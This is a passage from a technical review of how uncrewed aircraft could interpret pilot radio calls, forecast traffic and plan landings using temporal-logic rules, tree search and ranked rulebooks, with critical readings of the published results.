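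Next, the language model reduces the call to a single label. Each end of the runway has five labels, for taking off, landing, and entering the crosswind, downwind or base leg. Four more labels cover departures to the north, south, east and west, and two cover calls that are too vague or about something else. That makes 16 labels for an airport with one runway. If an aircraft makes no call for ten minutes, the system treats its intention as unknown.

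These labels are easy for a network to learn from, but they leave out some of the most useful information. None of them means "I'm extending my downwind leg" or "I'm following the Cessna." The call from the pilot at Half Moon Bay who promised to wait for traffic before turning base would probably get the same label as a call from a pilot who was already turning.

Finally, a neural network combines the label with the last 11 seconds of the aircraft's track. It predicts where the aircraft will be in two minutes as a weighted sum of 15 bell curves in three dimensions:

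p(g) = π₁ N(g; μ₁, C₁) + … + π₁₅ N(g; μ₁₅, C₁₅)

Here p(g) is the probability density at position g. Each bell curve N has a center μ, a spread C and a weight π, and the weights add up to one. If an airplane might land or leave, the network can put one curve near the runway and another several miles away. It makes a separate forecast for each aircraft because the researchers assume that pilots have already considered the other traffic when they announce a plan.

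The researchers tested the first three steps on 250 recorded calls, with and without the local information.

| | With local information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 34% | 61% |
| Speaker identified correctly | 95% | 64% |
| Intention labeled correctly | 83% | 33% |

The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in a human transcript. Although a third of the words were wrong, the system interpreted most calls correctly, since many errors don't change the meaning. But it gave 43 of the 250 calls the wrong label and attributed 13 to the wrong aircraft. A wrong attribution affects two forecasts, because one airplane is assigned another's intention and the airplane that made the call keeps an old one.

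Programs can also classify radio calls without a transcript. Tanvir, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Textual and Spectral Features for Robust Classification of Pilot Communications*, used 2,489 calls from a non-towered airport in Nebraska to train programs that decide whether a pilot is landing or taking off. The best program using transcripts was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a network using spectrograms, which are pictures of how loud each pitch is over time.

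That network used at most the first three seconds of each call, which the airport's name and the call sign can easily fill. It may therefore have learned partly from background noise, which probably differs between an airplane on the ground and one in the air. The task was also easier than the one at Georgia Tech, with two possible answers instead of 16 and no need to identify the speaker. Tanvir and colleagues had removed the calls whose meaning was uncertain. They wanted to count takeoffs and landings for airport managers, and the method seems better suited to that than to avoiding traffic.

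### How much the calls improve the forecast

On a week of recordings from Butler, the complete system's average error was 0.49 km, against 1.39 km for TrajAirNet, which doesn't use the radio. The standard deviation was 0.45 km, almost as large as the average. The two systems also use different networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the radio.

The researchers tried two ways of measuring how much information radio calls add. When they shuffled the intention labels among the aircraft, the average error rose by 0.16 km. It rose by 0.60 km when they removed the labels and trained a new network on tracks alone. They concluded that radio calls add substantial information.

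The two results are hard to reconcile. Random labels contain almost no information about what a particular pilot will do, yet the network's error with them was only about 0.65 km, so forecasts from the track alone should be able to do at least as well. The retrained network's error was about 1.08 km, so it was probably less accurate than a network using only tracks can be. The two increases in error may also not be directly comparable, because the paper describes the first as "best-of-N" error and the second as "sampled" error. The smaller figure, 0.16 km, seems the safer estimate of how much the labels reduced the error.

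Other results from the same paper support this. The average error was 0.58 km for aircraft whose intention was unknown, only slightly more than the 0.48 km for the rest. Calls nearly ten minutes old were about as useful as new ones. At Half Moon Bay, a pilot practicing landings called right base twice in five and a half minutes, so a ten-minute-old call can describe an earlier circuit. If such a call still helps, the network is probably learning something from it that stays true across circuits, such as which runway the pilot is using.

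Georgia Tech (2026) announced that the system had more than halved the error of the "current state-of-the-art approach," from nearly a kilometer to about 400 meters. That is generous, because GooDFlight and *ASCENT* both had smaller errors without using the radio in the two weeks for which results exist for all three. (Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues could use only the parts of those weeks with audio, so the comparison is rough.)

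Even so, radio calls could matter more than these averages suggest. Most flights at Butler follow the usual circuit, which a network can predict without radio calls. A call is most useful when a pilot is about to do something unusual, and such cases barely affect the average. A better test would score only the unusual flights, using labels that can describe them. The researchers haven't yet used the forecasts to steer an aircraft, even in simulation, and Georgia Tech lists this as a next step.

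### Listening for danger

Darrell and colleagues instead had language models read a transcript of the radio calls and a weather report and decide whether the situation was dangerous. They wanted a tool for reviewing flights afterward, though they also suggest its warnings could go to pilots.

Real recordings with reliable safety labels are scarce, so the researchers created their own data. A program chose the aircraft and their positions, GPT-4o wrote the radio calls, and people with flying experience checked the results. The test set contained 63 dangerous scenarios and 31 safe ones, all at Half Moon Bay. The researchers tested six models, varying the number of worked examples and whether the models used step-by-step reasoning. The table shows each model's best run.

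| Model | Dangers missed, of 63 | False alarms, of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 (0%) | 10 (32.3%) |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1 (1.6%) | 2 (6.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 (3.2%) | 2 (6.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 6 (9.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 (9.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Mistral-7B | 9 (14.3%) | 0 (0%) |

These figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because the researchers picked the best of six settings using the same scenarios that they report. Mistral's accuracy depended heavily on the setting, falling from 90 to 36 percent when they added six worked examples to its step-by-step reasoning. In a related test with three categories, Mistral often identified the hazard correctly in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer.

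A bigger difficulty is that two-thirds of the scenarios were dangerous, which is far more than at a real airport. Suppose that only one situation in 100 is dangerous and that a system performs as well as Claude did in this test, detecting 96.8 percent of dangers with 6.5 percent false alarms. The share of its alerts that are real is:

(0.968 × 0.01) / (0.968 × 0.01 + 0.065 × 0.99) ≈ 0.13

Out of 10,000 situations, the model would correctly flag 97 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 640 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only about 13 percent of its alerts would be real, compared with 97 percent in the test. With GPT-5.4's error rates, the share would be 3 percent. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 percent. The three models with no false alarms may or may not meet that standard, since a model with a true false alarm rate of 9 percent would still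 have about a 5 percent chance of raising none in 31 safe scenarios.

Real traffic would probably also trigger more false alarms than the synthetic calls did. The researchers told the models to treat any missing position call as a danger, but in the real recording from Half Moon Bay, one pilot announced his crosswind and base turns without a downwind call in between, a common lapse. The synthetic calls were also easier to follow, because every aircraft had its own computer-generated voice and each scenario was supposed to last less than 90 seconds.

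Many false alarms might be tolerable if an alert only made an aircraft's planner leave more room, but they would not be if each one caused a go-around. Response time is also a problem, because Claude took about 7.5 seconds per scenario in the three-category test, and an airplane at 120 knots covers a quarter of a nautical mile in that time.

### The wrong source for a rule

The researchers also gave another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the real recording from Half Moon Bay, flight data, the weather and a chart. Gemini labeled the near miss a hazard and attributed fault to the pilot who had turned base in front of the straight-in traffic. It wrote that an aircraft established on final has the right of way over aircraft in the pattern, and cited AC 90-66C, the FAA's 2023 circular. Darrell and colleagues present this as a correct identification of a right-of-way violation.

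That rule comes from § 91.113(g), not the circular. In the circular, the FAA gives straight-in traffic no "particular priority" and reminds pilots who fly instrument approaches in good weather that "they do not have priority over other VFR traffic." The weather was good that day. Gemini's answer may be right about which pilot was at fault, depending on where final begins, but the document it cited as support suggests the opposite. Gemini reported a confidence of 0.91 in that answer.

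It also seems to have missed that the straight-in calls probably came from two airplanes. The transcript given to Gemini attributes them all to one, which made the pilot's sensible plan to wait look like confusion, and Gemini described it as "ambiguous."

### An automatic voice already in use

Garmin Autoland, an emergency system that lands an airplane if the pilot becomes incapacitated, has made automated radio calls for several years. More than 2,500 aircraft now have it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*), but there is only one recorded use in a real emergency.

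Garmin Autoland's radio calls are fixed sentences with blanks for details such as the registration, airport and runway. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a British safety notice, lists all five messages. The first is a mayday call on the pilot's last active frequency, announcing that the automatic landing system is on. The system then waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*. The second message reports that the pilot is incapacitated and gives the aircraft's position, the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes until landing. On the emergency frequency, Autoland transmits a shorter message with the airport and runway.

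Within 12 nautical miles of the airport, Autoland switches one radio to the CTAF and repeats its plan every 90 seconds. If the airport has no CTAF, it uses the tower frequency or UNICOM. After landing, it warns others that a disabled aircraft is on the runway. A separate message is used when it has not yet found anywhere to land. AOPA, which tried the system in 2020, reported that it gave updates every 30 seconds and checked for other calls first to avoid transmitting over them.

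Autoland can announce its plan reliably because it never changes the plan to suit other traffic. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, it doesn't detect other aircraft, cannot give way and will not go around if something is blocking the runway. The FAA warns that it may land against the flow of traffic. These limits are acceptable in an emergency because an aircraft in distress has the right of way over all others. An uncrewed freighter on a routine delivery doesn't have that priority, so it would need to change its plans to suit other traffic and announce the changes.

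### When to call, what to promise and how to answer

Researchers have studied how to make radio calls much less than how to understand them. General Aviation News' *Researchers develop AI pilot that can navigate crowded airspace* (2022) reported that a Carnegie Mellon team believed its "AI pilot" could talk to pilots and controllers by radio. Four years later, the Georgia Tech team still describes making correct and informative calls as an open problem.

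Deciding when to call is the easiest part. A fixed interval like Autoland's is simple but can miss important moments. At 120 knots, an aircraft covers three nautical miles in 90 seconds, so it could fly all of base and final between two calls. Calling at each turn, as pilots do, works better. Calling more often than that could congest the CTAF, which carries only one call at a time. If five airplanes are flying circuits of five and a half minutes and each makes four five-second calls per circuit, the channel is already busy almost a third of the time, not counting calls from other airports that may share it.

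Deciding what to promise is harder, because a planner may revise its path every second while other pilots act on what they last heard. If an uncrewed Caravan announces that it is extending its downwind leg and then switches to a better path, a pilot who has already turned base in front of it could be in danger. The planner therefore needs to treat an announced plan as a commitment, changing it only for safety and announcing the change. Calls also need careful wording. A pilot who hears "traffic in sight" may assume that the Caravan will stay out of the way, but the Caravan might have only an ADS-B position for one of two airplanes ahead.

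Answering questions is probably the hardest part, because pilots can ask anything and often don't say whom they are asking. At Half Moon Bay, one pilot asked another, "is that you at 2,300?" The other said yes, and a few seconds later one of them announced that he would pass underneath. They had agreed on a safe way past each other in under 20 seconds, and none of Autoland's five messages would have helped. It was also hard to tell who was speaking, as the published transcript attributes all three calls to the same airplane.

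A language model could answer almost any question, but the answer might be wrong. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that acts as a controller. Its instructions list mistakes to avoid, such as inventing radio frequencies, telling an airplane waiting at the runway to contact ground control, and replying only "Roger" to a pilot who has made a request. An autonomous aircraft could limit such errors by using a language model to interpret the question but taking every fact in the reply, including the runway, the position and the next turn, from the planner.

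A remote pilot could answer for the aircraft as long as the radio link works. If the link fails, the aircraft has to recognize that a question is meant for it and reply before the other pilot acts on a guess. At Quincy, the King Air began its takeoff roll about 13 seconds before the airliner touched down.

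## Planning a landing that follows loosely binding rules

Once an uncrewed Caravan has forecast what the other aircraft will do, it has to choose its own path to the runway. Other pilots can anticipate its movements most easily if it flies the standard circuit. But the FAA only recommends much of that circuit, pilots vary it for good reasons, and the Caravan will sometimes need to vary it too. Its planner therefore has to prefer the standard circuit but be able to deviate from it.

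### Fixed routes and copied habits

The simplest planner follows a fixed list of points. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025), which describes software for flying drones from written instructions, includes a program that takes the runway's position and heading, the spacing between points, the heights and the direction of the pattern, and lays out a circuit using fixed angles. Such a route is easy to check in advance, but it doesn't change in response to traffic. An aircraft following it couldn't extend its downwind leg to let another airplane land first.

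The opposite approach is learning from demonstrations, also called imitation learning, in which a program learns to act as recorded experts did. In the simplest form, behavior cloning, engineers train a network to predict what a pilot did next from the situation the pilot was in. Nobody has to write down any rules, and the aircraft ends up flying much as local pilots do.

The network copies the pilots' shortcuts along with their skill. If many pilots at an airport cut the corner between downwind and final, the network will learn to cut it too. The recordings don't show whether a pilot cut it because the pattern was empty, because the wind was strong or out of habit. Small errors also build up, because once the aircraft drifts from the recorded paths, the network has few examples to work from and may steer it further off.

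Nobody seems to have counted how often pilots take shortcuts in the pattern, but Li, Rosman and colleagues (2021) measured how often drivers follow simple rules. *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Using Generative Adversarial Network* checked recordings from Boston and Singapore against two rules: stay near the center of the lane, and drive very slowly just before a stop sign, crosswalk or traffic light. Only 80.4 percent of the training samples obeyed both, so a car that copied these drivers perfectly would break a rule about a fifth of the time.

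*Follow The Rules* (Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) combines imitation of pilots with written rules in a planner for Butler, the Pennsylvania airport in the TrajAir recordings. A network trained on those recordings predicts what a pilot might do next. A search program then checks where each predicted action leads and favors paths that follow the traffic pattern.

### Writing the pattern as a formula

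The search program can favor those paths only if it can measure how well each one follows the pattern. Aloor and colleagues used signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that engineers developed STL to monitor and verify computer-controlled machines.

The smallest piece of an STL rule is a comparison, such as "height is above 900 feet." Larger rules join comparisons with "and," "or" and "not," and with words about time. "Eventually" (written ◇) means at least once, and "always" (□) means at every moment. "Until" means one condition must hold until another becomes true. Each of these can have a time limit, such as "within the next 60 seconds."

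Every rule also has a robustness, a number that is positive if a path satisfies the rule and negative if the path breaks it. Its size is the margin by which the path satisfies or breaks the rule. *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung and Pavone, 2022) gives the standard way to calculate robustness.

| Rule | Robustness |
|---|---|
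| Height is above 900 feet | Height minus 900 |
| Not A | The robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| Always A | The smallest value of A at any time |
| Eventually A | The largest value of A at any time |

For instance, an airplane whose height varies between 950 and 1,020 feet satisfies "always above 900 feet" with a robustness of 50.

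The landing rule in Aloor and colleagues' planner is:

Φ = ◇(Φ₁ ∧ ◇(Φ₂ ∧ ◇□Φ₃))

Here ∧ means "and." Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ are true when the aircraft is inside regions drawn around the downwind, base and final legs, respectively. The formula requires the aircraft to eventually reach downwind, then base, then final, and to stay on final. It fixes the order but not the route, so a wide circuit and a tight one can both satisfy it.

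Suppose a path goes 200 meters inside the downwind region and 50 meters inside the base region, but ends 30 meters outside the final region. Because the formula joins the three stages with "and," the path's robustness is the smallest of 200, 50 and −30, which is −30. The large margin in the downwind region does not offset the miss in the final region. A path that goes only 5 meters inside each region has a robustness of 5 and ranks higher.

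The words "and stay there" are weaker than they look, because on a path with an end, "eventually always on final" is true whenever the last point is on final. An aircraft that lined up, left and came back just before the end would score as well as one that stayed. A path that stops partway around the circuit gets a negative score however well the aircraft has flown, because it hasn't reached final yet. The search therefore often has to choose between paths with negative scores.

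### Searching through possible moves

To limit the choices, the planner builds each path from motion primitives, which are short standard maneuvers. Aloor and colleagues used 30 of them, combining two speeds (70 or 90 knots), three vertical speeds (level, or climbing or descending at 500 feet per minute), and five headings (straight ahead, or a turn of 45 or 90 degrees to either side). Each primitive lasts 20 seconds, so at 90 knots it covers half a nautical mile.

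If the planner chooses among 30 moves every 20 seconds, there are 30⁶, or about 729 million, possible sequences for the next two minutes. The planner can't check them all, and it can't just take the move that looks best now. An airplane at 1,000 feet on the downwind leg, one mile from the runway, could turn straight for the threshold and reach it in less than a minute. But if it descended at 500 feet per minute, it would arrive more than 500 feet up, too high to land.

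Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks ahead without trying everything. It builds a tree whose branches are sequences of moves and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which applies the method to choosing test maneuvers, divides it into four phases that repeat many times:

1. Selection: starting from the aircraft's present position, the program follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches the edge of the tree.
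2. Expansion: it adds a new position there.
3. Simulation: it estimates how good that position is, traditionally by continuing with quick, rough choices to see how things turn out.
4. Backpropagation: it passes the result back up the tree, updating the average result and the number of visits for every move along the way.

The selection score has to balance looking further into moves that have done well against testing moves that the program has hardly tried, which might be better still. MCTS therefore adds a bonus to each move's score, and the bonus shrinks as the program tries that move more often.

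### Adding the rule to the score

Aloor and colleagues changed this method in three places. First, they replaced the simulation phase with a cost map, which records how often aircraft in TrajAir flew through each position. Despite the name, a high value is good, because it means many pilots flew there.

Second, the learned network determines which moves the search tries first. It takes the last 11 seconds of the aircraft's track and a goal, which is either an end of the runway or a compass direction for departures. It then predicts the next 20 seconds of the track, and the program finds the motion primitives that best match the prediction. The researchers trained the network by generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network learns to distinguish the first network's moves from those of real pilots, and the first learns to produce moves that are harder to distinguish.

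Third, they added the robustness of the landing rule to the selection score. For a move a from position s, the score is:

U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c₁ × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) + c₂ × H(s,a)

Q is the average cost-map value of the positions the search has reached through that move. P is the probability the learned network assigns to the move. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position, and N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried the move. H is the average robustness of the paths that include the move. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how much weight exploration and the rule get.

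In an invented example, the search has visited the current position 16 times and tried two of the moves seven times each. One is a shortcut that pilots often take, and the other follows the pattern. With c₁ = 1, the middle term for each move is P × 4/8, or half of P.

| | Shortcut | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| P | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| H | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| U when c₂ = 0 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| U when c₂ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

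When the search ignores the rule, it chooses the shortcut because pilots like it. It switches to the pattern when c₂ reaches about 0.43, and still chooses the pattern when c₂ is 1.

That value works only for this case. For a milder shortcut with an H of 0.3, c₂ would have to exceed 3 for the planner to choose the pattern. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, a study of automated driving, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) say the main drawback of weights is that the right values depend heavily on the situation. Li and colleagues add that tuning gets harder with more weighted terms.

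The code that Aloor and colleagues published sets c₂ to 4,000 by default, c₁ to 1 and the number of tree searches to 50. With so few visits, the first two terms together can't differ by more than about 8 between two moves. Unless the code scales H to very small numbers, a difference of 0.002 in H outweighs them. The search therefore follows the rule almost regardless of habit, which mainly decides between moves that the rule scores almost equally.

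Fifty searches is also not many. If each search adds one position to the tree, as the researchers describe, the program examines 50 positions before each decision, while there are 900 ways to combine two moves. The learned network therefore has a lot of influence over which moves the search tries at all.

When the search ends, the planner picks a move at random, with each move's probability proportional to its visits. If the most-visited move received 80 percent of the visits at each of six decisions, the aircraft would have only about a 26 percent chance of choosing it all six times. The other moves may not be bad, but an aircraft sharing a traffic pattern should be more predictable than that.

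### What the test found

Aloor and colleagues tested the planner in a simulator with 100 random start and goal pairs. Some flights took off toward one of four compass directions, and others arrived from one of those directions to land. The planner replanned after every move. The table compares results with and without the rule, using the same search and learned network. A success means reaching the goal, and the rule score averages how fully the flights satisfied the formula.

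| Flight | Success without rule | Success with rule | Rule score without | Rule score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing from the north | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Landing from the south | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Landing from the east | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Landing from the west | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Takeoff to the north | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Takeoff to the south | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
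| Takeoff to the east | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Takeoff to the west | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| All flights | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Overall success rose from 0.1 to 0.7, which the researchers call a 60 percent improvement, though it is 60 percentage points. Most of the gain came from takeoffs, where the rule is only "eventually reach the goal" and does not cover the traffic pattern. Without that rule, the search relied on a cost map that does not depend on the goal, so only the learned network guided the search toward the goal until it happened to get there. The takeoff results mainly show that a search works better when its score includes the destination.

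The landing rule has a similar effect, because an aircraft that ends on final is nearly at the runway. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of following the pattern from the benefit of being guided toward the goal. A fairer comparison would reward both versions for getting closer to the goal and add the pattern rule to only one.

The landing success rate ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, depending on the direction of arrival. The researchers attributed the difficulty to the patterns an aircraft has to follow from different sides of the runway. Butler's runway runs roughly east to west, and arrivals from those two directions had the lowest success rates. An aircraft coming from the east to land toward the west is already lined up with the runway, but the rule requires it to go around to the downwind leg first. That might explain the result, but the 100 flights were divided among eight cases,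 so each rate is probably based on about a dozen flights.

The rule score can also be high when the landing fails. Arrivals from the east scored 0.8 on the rule but reached the runway 30 percent of the time.

The researchers repeated the test with a plain behavior-cloning network that isn't given the goal. Adding the rule raised its overall success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 but could not make up for the network's poor suggestions. With the rule, landings from each direction succeeded at a rate of only 0.2. For landings from the west, the rate had been 0.3 without the rule.

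### What the planner leaves out

The simulator has no wind. A 15-knot crosswind would push an aircraft about 150 meters sideways during one 20-second move if nothing corrected for it, which is three times the 50-meter margin on base in the earlier example. The simulator also has no other traffic, so the planner never has to follow anyone or give way. (*Learned Tree Search for Long-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Shared Airspace* (2023) describes a related planner that adds other aircraft.)

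The landing rule leaves out most of the law. It requires an aircraft to pass through three regions in order, but the aircraft could get from downwind to base by turning right through 270 degrees and still satisfy the rule. The rule also doesn't cover right of way or how to join the pattern.

Some of this would be easy to add. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) reports that earlier researchers had translated several of Britain's Rules of the Air into temporal logic, including one that required left turns in the vicinity of an airfield. They used a model checker, a program that searches a model of a system for violations, to test an aircraft's control software against the rules. But the full rules run to about 15,000 words, and formalizing all of them would be impractical. A programmer would also have to define "vicinity" and "final."

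A formula can also allow alternatives. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* describes one operator for stages that must happen in order and another that selects the option the path satisfies best. A rule built with these operators could accept either of the FAA's two ways of joining the traffic pattern from the far side of the airport.

Robustness is a poor guide for an aircraft that keeps replanning, because it also scores the path already flown. If an aircraft has dropped 100 feet below a height it should always keep, every continuation scores −100 or worse, and a prompt recovery scores the same as continued flight at that low height. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with "robustness-to-go," which scores only the path still ahead against whatever remains of the rule. In the paper's simulations,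 it improved performance over ordinary robustness.

Halder and colleagues found a related problem in driving. Two paths that leave the lane by the same distance get the same robustness, even if one car returns at once and the other never does. They solve this by counting how long a violation lasts as well as how large it is.

A search that favors following a rule can still choose a path that breaks it. Aloor and colleagues state that their method "provides no guarantees" and list theoretical guarantees, a more realistic simulator, and flight tests as future work.

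### Rules that the planner may not break

A stricter planner treats a rule as a hard constraint and rejects every path that breaks it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) applies this to a robot that learns by trial and error, enforcing STL rules during training as well as afterward. This is useful when a robot learns in the real world, where it could do damage before training ends.

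Hard constraints suit a rule like "never come within 500 feet of another aircraft," but not the traffic pattern, where there may be no path that satisfies every constraint. According to Halder and colleagues, this can happen because other people break the rules, the rules are too restrictive, or the planner has assumed something false. All three are likely at a non-towered airport.

When no path satisfies all the rules, a planner can relax some of them. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes a drone planner that can loosen the goals of its task and then plan again. But the planner still needs a way to decide which goals to loosen first.

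### Rules in order of importance

When rules conflict, a planner can use a rulebook, which is a list of rules ranked by priority. The planner breaks a lower rule only to satisfy a higher one. In Halder and colleagues' main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks an automated car's lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third, so the best path leaves the lane, passes the vehicle and returns.

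Comparing paths this way works like alphabetical order, in that the second rule matters only when paths tie on the first. Exact ties are rare, so a path that breaks the top rule by 3.005 units would beat one that breaks it by 3.006, however badly it broke the other rules. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into a few levels and combine the levels into one number, giving more important rules the higher digits.

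The same method would work for a landing. Suppose the Caravan is on downwind with another airplane on final, and its planner has rules to keep a safe distance (level 0 or 1), follow the pattern (levels 0 to 3) and avoid delay (levels 0 to 3). Each plan's score is 16 times the distance level plus 4 times the pattern level plus the delay level, and the planner chooses the plan with the lowest score.

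| Path | Distance | Pattern | Delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn base now | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Skip base and cut in ahead | 0 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Extend downwind by a mile | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Give up and fly another circuit | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Because the rules are ranked, no saving of time can justify flying too close to another aircraft. But the planner also accepts any delay to avoid the slightest departure from the pattern, so it chooses another whole circuit when most pilots would extend the downwind leg. If the designer decided that an extension of up to a mile doesn't count as a violation, that path would score 1 and the planner would choose it, so choosing the levels matters as much as choosing the order.

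Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, builds this kind of tolerance into rules about uncertain events. Each rule has a measure of risk, q, and an acceptable limit, γ. The planner compares only the excess:

e = max(0, q − γ)

Without a limit on acceptable risk, a planner that put collision risk first might never land, because flying away from the airport would usually be safer than joining the traffic. Suppose the collision risk is four in ten million for landing and one in ten million for leaving. If the limit is one in a million, neither option exceeds it, so they tie on collision risk and the planner chooses between them by the next rule. If that rule is to deliver the freight, the planner chooses to land.

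The planner can use a measure of risk other than the average of all outcomes. Wongpiromsarn's simulation of a car merging onto a highway averages only the worst outcomes, so that many uneventful merges don't mask a rare disaster. The method assumes a known limit on how quickly risk changes as the plan changes. This assumption may be hard to satisfy in a traffic pattern, where turning base a few seconds earlier can put an aircraft in front of another instead of behind it.

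Someone still has to rank the rules. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) allows two rules to be left unranked when neither is clearly more important, but Halder and colleagues point out that this can produce several best paths with no way to choose among them. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests, allows the ranking to vary with the situation. Its method starts with a default order and swaps groups of rules until the ranking matches people's judgments of example drives as closely as possible. Pilots could judge recorded landings in the same way, although Sloan's survey of instructors suggests they would often disagree.

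Ranked planning is fast enough for cars. Halder and colleagues tested 12 ranked rules, including one about making way for ambulances, on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. Their planner took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which handles one rule at a time, took 4.9 seconds and failed to find a path in 51.3 percent of scenarios. But each plan covered only three seconds of driving. Computing time grows in proportion to the length of the plan, so planning a two-minute landing with the same time steps would take about 15 seconds, during which an aircraft at 120 knots flies half a nautical mile. Longer steps, like Aloor and colleagues' 20-second moves, would reduce the computing time.

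### Training the rule into the controller

A planner can avoid most of this computing in flight if it learns the rule beforehand. Leung and Pavone trained a network to steer a simulated car-like robot, using a score that combined how robustly the robot satisfied an STL rule with how closely it matched 32 human demonstrations. The robot had to slow down inside one region, then nearly stop in another, while avoiding an obstacle.

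The network was worse at satisfying the rule when trained on the rule alone than when also trained on demonstrations. With the rule alone, the robot always passed to the right of the obstacle, so it couldn't reach the first region when that was on the left. Adding the demonstrations taught it to pass on either side. Demonstrations can therefore help a program find good maneuvers that it might miss by optimizing a rule alone.

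In use, the program checks whether the network is about to break the rule and, if so, adjusts part of the network on the spot. Leung and Pavone note that this doesn't guarantee success either. The approach is also harder to change than a search. If an airport switches to a right-hand pattern, Aloor and colleagues' planner needs a new formula, while a network trained on the old rule may need retraining.

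### When breaking a rule is the safe choice

Pilots can often leave the recommended pattern without special permission. Extending the downwind leg, going around or leaving the area to try again breaks no law, so a planner can treat these as ordinary options. However, § 91.126 prohibits right turns in a left-hand pattern when approaching to land.

The eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* allows a pilot facing an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action to deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations, but only as far as the emergency requires. The eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives the remote pilots of small drones the same permission. Both rules leave the decision to a person. If an uncrewed Caravan has lost its radio link and another airplane cuts in from the left, the software has to decide whether turning right is justified. A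 ranked planner can do that if it ranks avoiding a collision above following the rule on turn direction.

Engine failure is a clearer case, because the aircraft may not be able to complete a circuit. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) presents a planner that chooses an emergency landing site and a path to it. The planner adds up the time the aircraft would spend in busy airspace and weighs this against the number of people living under the path. In tests around Washington, D.C., its paths had a lower combined risk than those of a standard method. But it estimates traffic from past ADS-B recordings, so at a small airport it would not account for an airplane on final at that moment.

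Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automatic checking system approve any deliberate violation before the vehicle commits it. If neither approves, the vehicle should switch to a fail-safe maneuver that at least avoids a collision. A car can usually pull over or stop, but an aircraft would have to climb away, which is safe only if no other aircraft is above or ahead. A remote operator might also have only a few seconds to respond.

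Sticking to the rules can also create danger. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), several of the experts consulted said an automated car behind a cyclist should cross a double yellow line to overtake. They thought waiting could confuse and frustrate other drivers and make the road less safe.

Something similar can happen in a traffic pattern when three airplanes have extended their downwind legs behind a slow antique. An aircraft that turns base at the recommended 45-degree point will cut in front of all of them. To follow the Canadian rule about conforming to the pattern other aircraft have formed, a planner would need regions that move with the traffic, but the three regions in Aloor and colleagues' formula are fixed.

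## Planning around others who are also deciding

The tests of the landing planner in the previous section included no other traffic. In a real traffic pattern, the Caravan has to react to other pilots who are also reacting to it.

Suppose again that airplane A is on the downwind leg, airplane B is on a straight-in approach, and they would reach the runway 14 seconds apart. Each can continue or yield. If both continue, they may collide. If both yield, they lose time and may face the same choice again. For instance, if each adds a minute to its approach, they will still arrive 14 seconds apart.

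### Two stable outcomes

The table shows how many minutes each airplane loses in each case. The numbers are invented, and a dangerous conflict counts as 100 minutes.

| | B continues | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | A loses 100, B loses 100 | A loses 0, B loses 1 |
| A yields | A loses 1, B loses 0 | A loses 2, B loses 2 |

Two outcomes are stable: A continues and B yields, or B continues and A yields. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither pilot can save time by changing only their own choice. But A and B prefer different outcomes, and each has to choose without knowing what the other will do. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) calls this the equilibrium selection problem and points out that n aircraft merging at one point can have up to n! safe orders, which is 24 for four aircraft.

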